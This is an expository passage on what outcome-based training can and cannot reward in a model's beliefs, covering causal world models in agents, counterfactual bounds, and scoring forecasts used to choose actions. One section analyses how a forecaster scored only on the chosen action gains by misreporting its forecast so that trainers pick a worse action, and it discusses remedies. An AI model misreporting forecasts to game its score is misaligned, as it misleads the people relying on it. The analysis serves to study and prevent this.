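A model might score well without any belief about a hidden cause, even when outcomes can favour one such belief over its rivals. For example, it might memorise what worked in each situation. Several theorems limit how far this is possible for agents that perform well across enough different conditions. Anyone who can query such an agent freely can use its choices to reconstruct how the relevant parts of its environment work, so the agent must contain that information in some form.

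### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem of this kind for agents that make a single decision. When conditions change, the agent knows what has changed and must choose well without further training. Its regret is the average reward it loses compared with the best possible choice.

To apply the method to the earlier pump example, suppose an agent orders one spare part for each pump whose alarm keeps sounding. It earns 1 if the part fixes the pump and 0 otherwise. The cause is either a worn bearing or a faulty sensor, and p is the probability that the bearing is worn. An optimal agent orders a bearing whether p is 0.6 or 0.8, so we can infer little about p from this choice alone.

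Now suppose engineers leave a fraction q of the pumps as they are and install a good bearing and a faulty sensor in the rest. The agent knows q but not which pumps the engineers altered. A new bearing is now the right part with probability qp, so the best choice switches from a bearing to a sensor when qp falls below 1/2. An analyst who varies q and sees the agent switch at q = 0.625 can infer that p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. If p were 0.6, the agent would switch at q ≈ 0.83.

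The same procedure also reveals earlier causes. Suppose the agent switches at q = 0.56 when the engineers break the oil seal on every pump, and at q = 0.83 when they make sure every seal is sound. These values imply that the probability of wear is 0.9 with broken seals and 0.6 with sound ones. The seal therefore affects wear, although the reward doesn't depend on the seal directly. In the general proof, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the reward and work backwards through their causes, recovering both the causal links and the probabilities attached to them.

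The more regret an agent may have, the less precisely its switching point reveals p. An agent whose regret may be as high as 0.1 could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69 when p is 0.8, so the analyst's estimate of p could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. With a maximum regret of 0.01, the range of the estimate narrows to 0.79–0.81. In the general theorem, too, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Causal effects about as small as the regret may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and found that even agents with fairly high regret revealed the causal structure much more accurately than random guessing would.

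They also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find choices with low regret, and that the regret grows in proportion to the model's errors. An approximate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness.

### What the theorem assumes

The analyst must know the reward function and which variables are relevant, and must be able to query the agent under any mixture of interventions on those variables. The analyst doesn't need to know how the variables affect one another, and the agent doesn't need to observe them all. The best choice must also depend on the state of the environment. If ordering a bearing were always best, the analyst could learn nothing about the pumps from the agent's choices.

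Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned and have zero volume in parameter space. For instance, a variable might change the reward's spread but not its average, so an agent that maximises average reward would not need to know about it.

In the original theorem, the agent's decision cannot alter the environment variables that determine its reward. This holds for classifying an image, but not for a robot that moves through a factory and handles tools. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, including some that make a series of decisions with incomplete information. It also identifies conditions under which an analyst can recover the full causal model from one robust agent's choices and use it to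 find the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under interventions on every relevant variable, including the hidden ones. A model trained only on undisturbed pumps receives no reward for what it would do if engineers swapped the parts. Richens and Everitt point out that an incentive to learn a causal model is not enough if the training data don't identify one. A model that sees many pairs of symptoms and diagnoses can learn how often they occur together, but the pairs alone generally don't reveal which causes which. Such a model cannot be robust to all the interventions in the theorem, however well it scores in training. The theorem therefore applies to hidden causes in ordinary training only to the extent that training varies them in ways that change the best choice.

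### How long-term goals reveal probabilities

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe them fully and get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

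Suppose an analyst wants to know how likely a reset button is to restart a machine. The analyst offers the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left, then press the button ten times and get at most k restarts
- turn right, then press the button ten times and get more than k restarts

The agent must return the machine to the same state before each press. Its first turn shows which result it treats as more likely. As the analyst raises k from zero, an optimal agent's first turn changes from right to left when k reaches the median number of restarts. With ten presses that each work with probability 0.3, the change comes at k = 3. It would also come there for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35, so ten presses give only a rough estimate. With 100 presses, a change at k = 30 narrows the range to 0.296–0.306.

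Each press adds two sub-goals, so an agent that can pursue deeper goals reveals more precise probabilities. If p is the true probability, the error in the analyst's estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For 100 presses, the depth is 201. With p = 0.3, the bound is 0.046 for an optimal agent and 0.065 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If p is 0.001, it allows an error of about 0.003 even for an optimal agent, so the agent's choices might not distinguish the event from an impossible one.

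Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes put no bound on any single transition probability. Their proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. In other environments, the agent's choices can show which of two actions is more likely to reach a target, but the agent needs only this ranking to act well.

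Models trained on immediate outcomes can still need accurate probabilities. A forecaster trained with a strictly proper score is scored on one outcome at a time, but it has to state a probability, and it scores best on average by stating the correct one. The agents studied by Richens and Everitt each make only one decision, but they reveal probabilities because the analyst can compare their options with a known mixture, as with the fraction q of unaltered pumps.

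Richens and colleagues trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They then tried to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The recovery worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, and the theorem guarantees nothing for such agents. However, the researchers built the agents to plan with an explicit model of the environment, so the experiment tests whether an analyst can recover a world model, not whether training would produce one in an agent built without it.

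These theorems are about the information in an agent's policy, the rule that links its situation and goal to its actions. A vast table listing the right action for every case would contain the same information. Richens and colleagues therefore say their result doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

### When goals refer only to observations

The theorem about long-term goals assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, so it doesn't by itself cover hidden causes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and also allows agents to act partly at random, if δ is below one half. The conclusion still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

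The goals in the proof refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has done so. To choose its first move, the agent has to know which of the two results is more likely. After that, it can act at random and will eventually pass through the required states as often as necessary. The agent has no time limit, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

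The conclusion fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. Cifuentes points out that an agent can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, if every state produces the same observation, knowing the states can't help the agent achieve any goal about observations.

In outcome-based training, the limit depends on what the trainers observe. Trainers who can see the real state can reward an agent for reaching it, even if the agent cannot see it. If the state is hidden from the trainers, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will represent anything about it beyond its effects on the results the trainers observe.

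### Which distinctions a model can ignore

A model also doesn't need to represent differences that never affect its predictions or rewards. Christopher Grimm and colleagues made this idea precise for planning agents in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Such an agent uses its model of the environment to calculate the expected immediate reward of following a policy from a given state, plus the expected value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states if this calculation gives the same result with either model for every state, policy and function.

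The agent can use either model for those calculations, even if they describe the environment very differently. Adding more policies or value functions rules out more models. When the sets include every possible policy and value function, only the correct model remains. The game-playing system MuZero is a practical example. Its developers trained its internal model to predict rewards, values and moves, but not to reconstruct the board or screen.

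A small example shows when a model can merge two hidden states without losing reward. A pump's damaged bearing may be pitted or corroded, and the operator can keep the pump running or replace the bearing. The table gives the reward for each choice.

| State of the bearing | Keep running | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 6 |
| Pitted | 4 | 6 |
| Corroded | 4 | 6 |

If the bearing is healthy with probability h, running the pump is worth 10h + 4(1 − h), or 4 + 6h, which is more than 6 whenever h is above 1/3. This value doesn't depend on how likely pitting is relative to corrosion. A model can therefore merge the two into one state, "damaged", if they also have the same later effects. No reward computed from these results can favour one belief about the kind of damage over another.

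When a model is uncertain about the state, it may need to distinguish two states that have the same best action, because the size of the possible loss also affects its choice. Suppose running a corroded pump earns only 2. Replacement is still the best choice for either kind of damage, so a model that always identified the state correctly could treat pitting and corrosion alike. But suppose a model gives the bearing a 40% chance of being healthy. If the only alternative is pitting, running is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and the model should leave the bearing in. If the only alternative is corrosion, running is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and the model should replace it.

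New tasks can also make a distinction matter. If an oil additive stops corrosion but does nothing for pitting, a model that merged the two can't predict when the additive will help. Training without the additive didn't reward separating them. Richens and Everitt obtain a nearly complete causal model because they require good choices under so many conditions that nearly all differences matter.

### Beliefs about hidden states inside a transformer

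A distinction between hidden causes can matter for a model's later predictions in a sequence even if it doesn't affect the next one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues studied this by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in sequences from hidden Markov models. They knew the rules that generated each sequence, so they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state at every point. They then tested whether a linear formula could recover that belief from the network's activations.

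One of the processes has three hidden states and three tokens, both labelled A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or changes to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state produces its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A should give state A a probability of 0.85. If another A follows, this rises to 0.97. If a B follows instead, the probabilities of states A, B and C become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

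The beliefs that an observer could reach form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues recovered this fractal from the transformer's activations, although its training data contained only tokens, not the states.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear formula could recover the beliefs even from a network that represented only the next-token probabilities. In this process, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.11 plus 0.66 times the current belief in state A, and the same formula holds for B and C.

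Another process in the study separates the two. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ, and then starts again. It has five hidden states. Three of them give the same next prediction, with 0 and 1 equally likely: the state before the first bit, the state after a first bit of 0 and the state after a first bit of 1. These three states have different consequences later in the sequence.

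The researchers could still recover the beliefs, though they had to combine activations from several layers. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions. Training can reward this extra information because a transformer can use its activations at one position to predict tokens at later ones. Storing it is not strictly necessary, since the network can also recompute what it needs from the earlier tokens.

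Shai and colleagues studied simple artificial processes and used the correct beliefs to fit their linear formulas. Their results show that next-token training can produce detailed beliefs about states that never appear in the data. A similar search is harder in a language model because researchers usually don't know the ideal belief about a speaker's motive or a patient's illness.

### Predicting orbits without learning forces

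In an experiment with planetary orbits, good predictions did not lead to the expected model of the underlying causes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then applied their inductive bias probe, using 100 small datasets. The target in each dataset was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the transformer had organised orbits by these quantities, it should have given similar answers for systems with similar values. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for very similar ones.

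The researchers also trained the transformer to predict gravitational forces and searched for a formula that summarised its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. Three didn't depend on distance at all. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law in every sample.

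A model can predict a planet's motion without representing forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them, and a network can likewise fit a curve to a planet's past positions and extend it.

The failed force predictions are limited evidence about what the transformer learned. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, apart from the effect of its tiny pull on its sun, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow almost the same orbit while experiencing very different forces. Training on orbits therefore barely rewarded the transformer for representing the planet's mass, which it needed for the force test. But missing masses don't easily explain the three formulas without distance, because a transformer that had learned the rest of Newton's law should still have predicted that force falls with distance. The formula search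 may also make the model's errors look stranger than they are, because it will find some expression that fits even poor predictions.

Another objection is that the probe tests what a model learns easily from new data, which may differ from what it already represents. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study by Li and colleagues of a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they edited those activations, its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. But in the Othello test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, training on games did not make a transformer more likely to treat identical boards alike. It scored 0.70 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained network scored 0.71. Both findings could hold for the same model if it uses the board to predict moves but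 doesn't rely on it when learning something new.

The Othello models' mistakes suggest that they learned to track which moves are legal rather than the full board. When asked to reconstruct the board, a model often got some pieces wrong but still arrived at exactly the right legal moves. The models also treated two different boards more alike if they allowed the same next moves. Merging such boards doesn't hurt the next prediction, although the games may later develop differently. It does hurt other uses, since models with better probe results also did better at new tasks that depended on the whole board, such as working out which player had more pieces.

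Changing the inductive bias can produce a different result from orbital data. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation with a network that had his laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports progress with much less built-in physics. Its transformer predicted positions as continuous numbers, whereas the earlier transformer had chosen among thousands of small intervals, and it was trained with noise added to the past positions. These changes led it to represent the ellipses that planets follow. Also restricting its attention to the most recent positions led it to represent forces instead.

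A simple approximation helps to explain why the restriction matters. If x₁ and x₂ are a planet's last two positions, a is its acceleration at x₂ and Δ is the time between observations, the next position is roughly

2x₂ − x₁ + aΔ².

A network given a long stretch of a planet's orbit can fit an ellipse to it, but one given only the last two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. The planet's own mass makes almost no difference to the prediction, so learning the force itself would barely improve even this second network's predictions.

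## Can outcomes reward beliefs about mechanisms and about what would have happened otherwise?

A model that only forecasts often doesn't need a correct belief about the mechanism behind its observations. The belief starts to matter when someone intervenes, or looks back and asks what a different choice would have led to. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal claims into three levels, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with medical questions. What a symptom indicates about a disease is a question about association. Whether aspirin will cure a headache is a question about an intervention. Whether aspirin cured this morning's headache is a question about a counterfactual, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it.

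A structural causal model can answer questions at all three levels. It has a function for each observed variable, called the variable's mechanism, that computes the variable's value from other variables and unobserved background factors. It also assigns probabilities to the background factors. To predict the result of an intervention, we replace one variable's function with a fixed value and recompute the other variables. To answer a counterfactual question about a particular case, we first keep only the values of the background factors that fit what actually happened, then do the same.

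Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that data at one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next. For almost every structural causal model, another model matches it on everything at the lower level but differs on something at the higher one. The exceptions have zero volume, as in the theorem of Richens and Everitt. There are no exceptions when going from association to intervention. When going from interventions to counterfactuals, one exception is a model in which the outcome always copies its cause.

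If training draws only on the lower level, two such models make the same predictions about the training data, so they get the same score under any outcome-based rule. The theorem guarantees only that the lower level leaves some higher-level question unanswered, and the gap may be small. Assumptions can also close the gap, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible.

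### Passive records, experiments and a model's own actions

Passive records can mislead badly, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with an invented population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors give it mostly to people with high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients develop. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. A model trained on these records with a strictly proper score would learn to forecast those figures. But if a health official gave everyone the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would.

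Someone who knew that the doctors' choices depended only on blood pressure and chance could work out the drug's effect from the same records. Among patients with high blood pressure, 100% survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among the others, 1.6% survive with it and 31% without it. Weighting the two groups by size gives the correct overall survival rates of 25% with the drug and 40% without it. But no one could confirm the assumption about the doctors from the records. If the doctors had also relied on some unrecorded sign of resistance, the calculation could be wrong, and the training score would not reveal the error.

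Random assignment removes the need for this assumption. A forecast of survival after random assignment is a forecast of the drug's effect, so a strictly proper score rewards the right belief about it. Experimental outcomes can also reward beliefs about the direction of causation. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a chain of causes from X through Z to Y produces the same records as a chain from Y through Z to X. If experimenters set X themselves, Y changes only in the first case.

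A model's own actions can serve as experiments, and Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention. Only the model's input and perhaps some random numbers affect which action it chooses. Among cases with the same input, the actions are therefore as good as randomly assigned, and the results show their effects. This doesn't hold if the model learns from a log of other people's actions, such as those of doctors who saw the patient when the model sees only the chart. The results also show only the effects of actions the model takes. A model that always prescribes the drug learns nothing from its rewards about untreated patients. Richens and Everitt could recover a causal model from agents, but those agents had to choose well under a far wider range of interventions.

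Even unlimited experiments leave some counterfactual questions open. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with or without a treatment, and patients who don't recover die. One hypothesis is that the treatment never makes a difference. Another is that it kills every patient who would have recovered without it and saves every patient who would have died. Both hypotheses imply the same result for every experiment. But if a treated patient died, the first implies that the patient would have died anyway, and the second implies that the patient would have lived without the treatment.

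### How many alarms does a new bearing prevent?

In the pump example, alarms follow 20% of replacements and 60% of cases where the old bearing stays in. Suppose a coin toss decided which pumps got new bearings. For what share of pumps would the alarm sound with the old bearing but not with a new one?

If each pump has a definite outcome under either action, it must respond in one of four ways. Let h be the share of pumps in which a new bearing would cause an alarm. Given h, the two alarm rates determine the other three shares.

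| How the pump responds | Share of pumps | Lowest h | Highest h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only if the old bearing stays | 40% + h | 40% | 60% |
| Alarm only if the bearing is replaced | h | 0% | 20% |
| Alarm either way | 20% − h | 20% | 0% |
| Silent either way | 40% − h | 40% | 20% |

For example, the second and third rows contain the pumps that sound an alarm after a replacement, and their shares add up to 20% whatever h is. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0% and 20%, and replacement prevents an alarm in 40% to 60% of pumps. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) uses the term "responders" for cases where treatment causes the good outcome.

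Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general formula. If the good outcome has probability P₁ with the action and P₀ without it, the share of responders satisfies

max(0, P₁ − P₀) ≤ share ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀).

For the pumps, P₁ is 0.8 and P₀ is 0.4, so h is between zero and 20%. These bounds are sharp, which means that every value between them fits the experimental data. A million more replacements would give very precise estimates of the two alarm rates, but h doesn't affect either rate, so the range would stay the same. A model that believes h is zero therefore scores the same as one that believes it is 20%.

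The range is narrow when one action has a nearly certain result. If alarms followed only 1% of replacements, the share would lie between 59% and 60%.

If a mechanic replaced the bearing in a particular pump and the pump stayed silent, the probability that the replacement was the reason is between 0.4/0.8 = 50% and 0.6/0.8 = 75%. Tian and Pearl apply the same reasoning to lawsuits, where courts have often held a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. If no hidden factor distorts the comparison, a risk that more than doubles means the exposure was probably the cause in an exposed person who fell ill. Tian and Pearl point out that the test is conservative, because the probability can be above one half even when the risk has less than doubled.

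### What can narrow the range

If replacement never causes an alarm, h is zero and the share of responders is exactly 40%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. A new bearing seems unlikely to cause an alarm, but a careless mechanic might cause one by misaligning the shaft while fitting it.

Passive records can refute the assumption when trainers combine them with an experiment. Suppose experienced mechanics use their own judgement in everyday work and replace half the bearings, and only 10% of all pumps then sound an alarm. Replacing every bearing would make 20% sound one. So in at least 10% of all pumps, the mechanics must have left the bearing alone and avoided an alarm that replacing it would have caused. This raises the lower bound on h to 10%, so replacement prevents an alarm in 50% to 60% of pumps.

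A training score can reflect this difference. If h were zero, 20% of pumps would sound an alarm whatever anyone did, so a model with that belief would forecast an alarm rate of at least 20% for the mechanics' pumps. The real rate is 10%, so that forecast would score worse than an accurate one.

More information about each pump can also narrow the range. In the original example, 80% of pumps had a worn bearing and 20% had a faulty sensor. Suppose engineers record which fault each pump has. Among pumps with worn bearings, replacement lowers the alarm rate from 60% to 10%, so it prevents an alarm in 50% to 60% of them. Among pumps with faulty sensors, the rate is 60% either way, so replacement could prevent an alarm in 0% to 40% of them. Over all pumps, the range shrinks to 40% to 56%. If engineers also know that a new bearing can't affect a faulty sensor, then replacement prevents no alarms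 in the second group, and the overall range shrinks to 40% to 48%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops methods for using partial causal knowledge in this way.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give the condition under which the range narrows to a single value. Within each recorded group, the result of at least one of the two actions must be certain. In the simplest case, with only one group, they call this "a most unusual state of affairs".

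### Should we drop questions that data cannot answer?

The statistician Philip Dawid objected to building causal inference on quantities like h. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000), he pointed out that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions made about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He thought counterfactuals were unnecessary for predicting an action's effects and could mislead. He accepted that they matter for explaining past events, but warned that the answer may stay ambiguous even with unlimited data. He also endorsed a principle he called Jeffreys's Law, which requires models that no observation can distinguish to lead to the same inferences.

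Dawid and Senn apply this view to medicine. To maximise recoveries, a doctor needs only the recovery rates with and without treatment, and any rule that departs from them because of a guess about individual counterfactuals will cure fewer people. Likewise, replacing 100 pump bearings means 40 fewer alarms, whether it prevents 40 and causes none or prevents 60 and causes 20. An operator who wants as few alarms as possible can therefore ignore h, and it doesn't matter that training can't reward a belief about it. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2021) recasts the whole subject as "assisted decision-making".

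This argument works only if the total number of alarms is all that matters. An operator legally liable for alarms that its mechanics cause might count each one as three times as bad as one they fail to prevent. For this operator, replacing 100 bearings is worth 40 points if h is zero and 60 − 3 × 20 = 0 points if h is 20%.

In 2023 Mueller and Pearl argued that decision-makers need counterfactual analysis, and gave an example in which apparently nothing else would detect a harmful treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) objects that the comparison was uneven, because only the counterfactual analysis used the available non-experimental data. It proves that when both approaches use the same data, they always agree about whether there is harm. For example, replacing the pumps that the mechanics would leave alone raises their alarm rate from 20% to 40%.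 Trainers could measure this ordinary effect by asking the mechanics for their choice and then deciding by coin toss instead. The experiment would show that replacement harms some pumps, but it would give the liable operator only a range for h.

Pearl instead replied to Dawid that the disputed questions are testable. In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2000), he treats "Did aspirin cure my headache?" as shorthand for a prediction about how likely aspirin is to help with the next headache of someone whose last headache went away after they took it. Researchers can test this prediction by following the same people through many headaches, provided the people don't change in the meantime.

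If each pump always responded the same way, this method would work for bearings too. Engineers could switch a pump back and forth between an old bearing and a new one, see which of the four types it was, and reward a model for forecasting the next result. But if alarms also depend on chance events that differ from day to day, engineers can learn only each pump's alarm rates from repeated trials, not what would have happened last Tuesday with the other bearing.

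Pearl also argued that if the answer to a counterfactual question affects no decision, a wrong answer is harmless. If it does affect decisions, he argued, we can test it by whether those decisions turn out to be correct. The second claim is too optimistic. A court may award damages because it concludes that a drug caused a death, and later events may never show whether it was right.

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) proposes a compromise. He agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't invent hidden variables that fix every outcome in advance, but he argues that counterfactuals can have definite probabilities without them. If a model includes every real cause of an outcome, any remaining randomness is pure chance, and the results under two different actions are independent. For the pumps, the probability of an alarm with the old bearing and silence with a new one would then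 be 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%.

The difficulty is knowing that no cause is missing from the model. We can't tell this from alarm rates, so a score based on them can't reward 48% over 40% or 60%. Beckers expects his method to be useful mainly where we can establish that a model is complete, as with manufacturing processes and computer programs that people have built.

### Why forecasts about rejected actions go unscored

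Even beliefs that experiments could test earn no reward if nobody runs the experiments. This causes trouble when people use a model's forecasts to choose an action, as the mechanic does with the bearing. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. Trainers ask for a forecast for each action, take the action with the higher forecast, and score only that action's forecast, by its squared error.

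If the model forecasts honestly, the trainers choose A, and the model's expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 0.09 for A and 0.1 for B, the trainers choose B, which succeeds one-sixth as often as A, and the model's expected error falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false forecast for A doesn't add to this error because A wasn't chosen.

Squared error favours B because an honest forecast's expected error, p(1 − p), is smaller when the result is more predictable. Other scoring rules can't fully solve the problem when the action is chosen this way. Once the forecast for A is 0.6, any forecast for B below 0.6 leads to the same action and the same score, so the score doesn't reward accuracy about B.

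Reinforcement learning makes outputs that score well more likely, and low forecasts for A score well whether or not the model understands why. Trainers can remove this incentive by treating the choice of action as fixed and adjusting only the forecast for the chosen action, but then mistakes can persist. If the model starts with a forecast of 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the trainers take B every time, and nothing corrects the forecast for A.

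*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses forecasters who may also care about the decision for other reasons. In its example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster gets a kickback from the hall. Suppose the mayor chooses the hall if the forecast probability of rain is at least 0.5, and the forecaster believes it is 0.4. Reporting 0.5 adds only 0.01 to the forecaster's expected squared error, so even a small kickback makes the false report worthwhile.

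Boutilier proposes a payment that becomes a proper score once we add the forecaster's own interest in the decision. For instance, the mayor could pay the forecaster the value of the kickback whenever the ceremony stays in the park. To do this exactly, the mayor must know how much the forecaster stands to gain. If the mayor knows this only roughly, Boutilier can still bound how far the forecast will stray from the truth.

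### Taking every action some of the time

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of several possible actions and the organiser uses the prices to choose one. These markets have the same problem as the model with actions A and B. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains a remedy that Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues found in 2011. The organiser chooses an action at random, giving each one a positive probability, and divides the score by the probability of the chosen action.

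To see why this works, let φ_j be the probability of taking action j and e_j the expected error of the forecast for it. The total expected error is

Σ_j φ_j · (e_j / φ_j) = Σ_j e_j.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing them. The forecaster does best by making each e_j as small as possible, which under a strictly proper score requires an honest forecast for every action.

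Suppose the trainers take the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. An honest model's expected total weighted error is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If it reports 0.09 for A, the expected error for A rises to 0.24 + (0.6 − 0.09)² = 0.50, and the total to 0.59. The weighting is essential because, with the same random choice but no weighting, honest forecasts would have an expected error of 0.225 and the false report only about 0.13.

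The remedy lowers the trainers' average success rate from 0.6 to 0.55 if they take B one time in ten. They can take B less often, but then its weight grows and the score becomes much noisier. To estimate B's expected error of 0.09 with a standard error of the same size, they need about 80 decisions if they take B one time in ten, and about 8,100 if they take it one time in a thousand. The proof also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected payoff, and someone who dislikes risk may object to a small chance of a penalty multiplied by a thousand.

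When an action is dangerous, the harm from sometimes taking it may be unacceptable. If B might destroy the plant, the trainers must still be willing to take it occasionally. If they say they might take B but never would, its probability is zero and its forecast again goes unscored. The method therefore works worst for forecasts about disasters people intend to avoid, which may be the forecasts they most want to trust.

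### What trainers can learn without randomising

In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied what a decision-maker can learn from an expert without choosing actions at random. The expert recommends an action and forecasts its result. The decision-maker always follows the recommendation, then pays the expert based on the forecast and the result. They proved that if the payment encourages the expert to recommend the best action, it can strictly encourage the expert to reveal only that action's expected value beyond the recommendation itself.

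When an action can only succeed or fail, a simple payment achieves this. The trainers give one point for success and subtract the squared error. A model that honestly forecasts success with probability p then expects

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This increases with p, so the model does best by recommending the action most likely to succeed. Its expected score is 0.36 points for recommending A and 0.01 for recommending B. Forecasting r instead of p lowers the expected score by (p − r)², so the model also does best by stating p honestly.

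With more possible results, the trainers can't get the whole forecast this way. Suppose one action always earns 5, and another earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. If experts expected to be paid more for recommending the safe action, they would also expect to be paid more for recommending one that always earned slightly less than 5, even though the risky action would then have the higher expected value. Honest experts must therefore expect the same payment for recommending either of two actions with equal expected value.

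This equality removes any strict reason to reveal the rest of the forecast. Suppose a third action earns 5 half the time and 0 or 10 a quarter of the time each. An honest forecast for it must earn the same expected payment as an honest forecast for either of the other two. As in the general model of Frongillo and Kash, the expected payment for a fixed forecast is linear in the expert's probabilities. The third action's probabilities are the average of the other two's, so if the expert uses its forecast for each of them, the expected payments average to what honest forecasts would earn. Neither payment can be higher than the honest one, so both must equal it. An expert who recommends the safe action therefore loses no expected payment by describing it as the third one.

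Trainers who always follow the recommendation can thus learn how good it is, but they cannot score the model's beliefs about the alternatives. Because the model's reward also depends on success, training reinforces anything the model does to bring success about, not only giving better advice.

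## Can outcomes reward beliefs about what someone intends or wants?

We infer what people want from what they do, but their choices also depend on what they believe. Suppose people carry an umbrella when the probability they give to rain, times how much they dislike getting wet, exceeds how much they dislike carrying it. Ann gives rain a probability of 0.2, and her dislike of getting wet is 10. Ben gives it 0.5, and his dislike is 4. Both products are 2, so each of them carries an umbrella whenever their dislike of carrying it is below 2. A model trained to forecast Ann's choices therefore gets the same score whether it treats her as someone who hates getting wet or as someone who expects rain.

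New evidence can separate the two, but only if an umbrella is as much of a burden on a wet day as on a dry one. Suppose it is, and Ann and Ben hear a weather forecast that multiplies the odds of rain by four. Ann's probability rises to 0.5 and Ben's to 0.8, so Ann now carries an umbrella at any cost below 5, and Ben at any cost below 3.2. Now suppose instead that an umbrella with a stated cost of c burdens Ben by 0.4c in the rain and by 1.6c in dry weather. His limit is still 2 without the forecast, but with the forecast it is 5, the same as Ann's. He makes the same choices as Ann at every cost and after any evidence.

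This happens because expected utility multiplies the probability of each state of the world by the value of the outcome in that state. We can raise one factor and lower the other to match without changing any choice. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane analysed this problem of state-dependent utility in 1990. Leonard Savage derived unique probabilities from choices only by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state, an assumption that choices alone can't confirm.

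An intervention can help separate what people believe from what they want. Suppose experimenters toss a coin each day to decide whether to run sprinklers over the path. If Ann and Ben both believe the sprinklers have a 50% chance of running, and mind them exactly as much as rain, Ann will carry an umbrella at any cost below 5 and Ben only below 2. Their beliefs now match, so the difference must come from what they want. Doctors face a practical version of this problem when a patient refuses an operation. They should respect the patient's dread of a scar, but the patient may instead be overestimating the danger, which they can correct.

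### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

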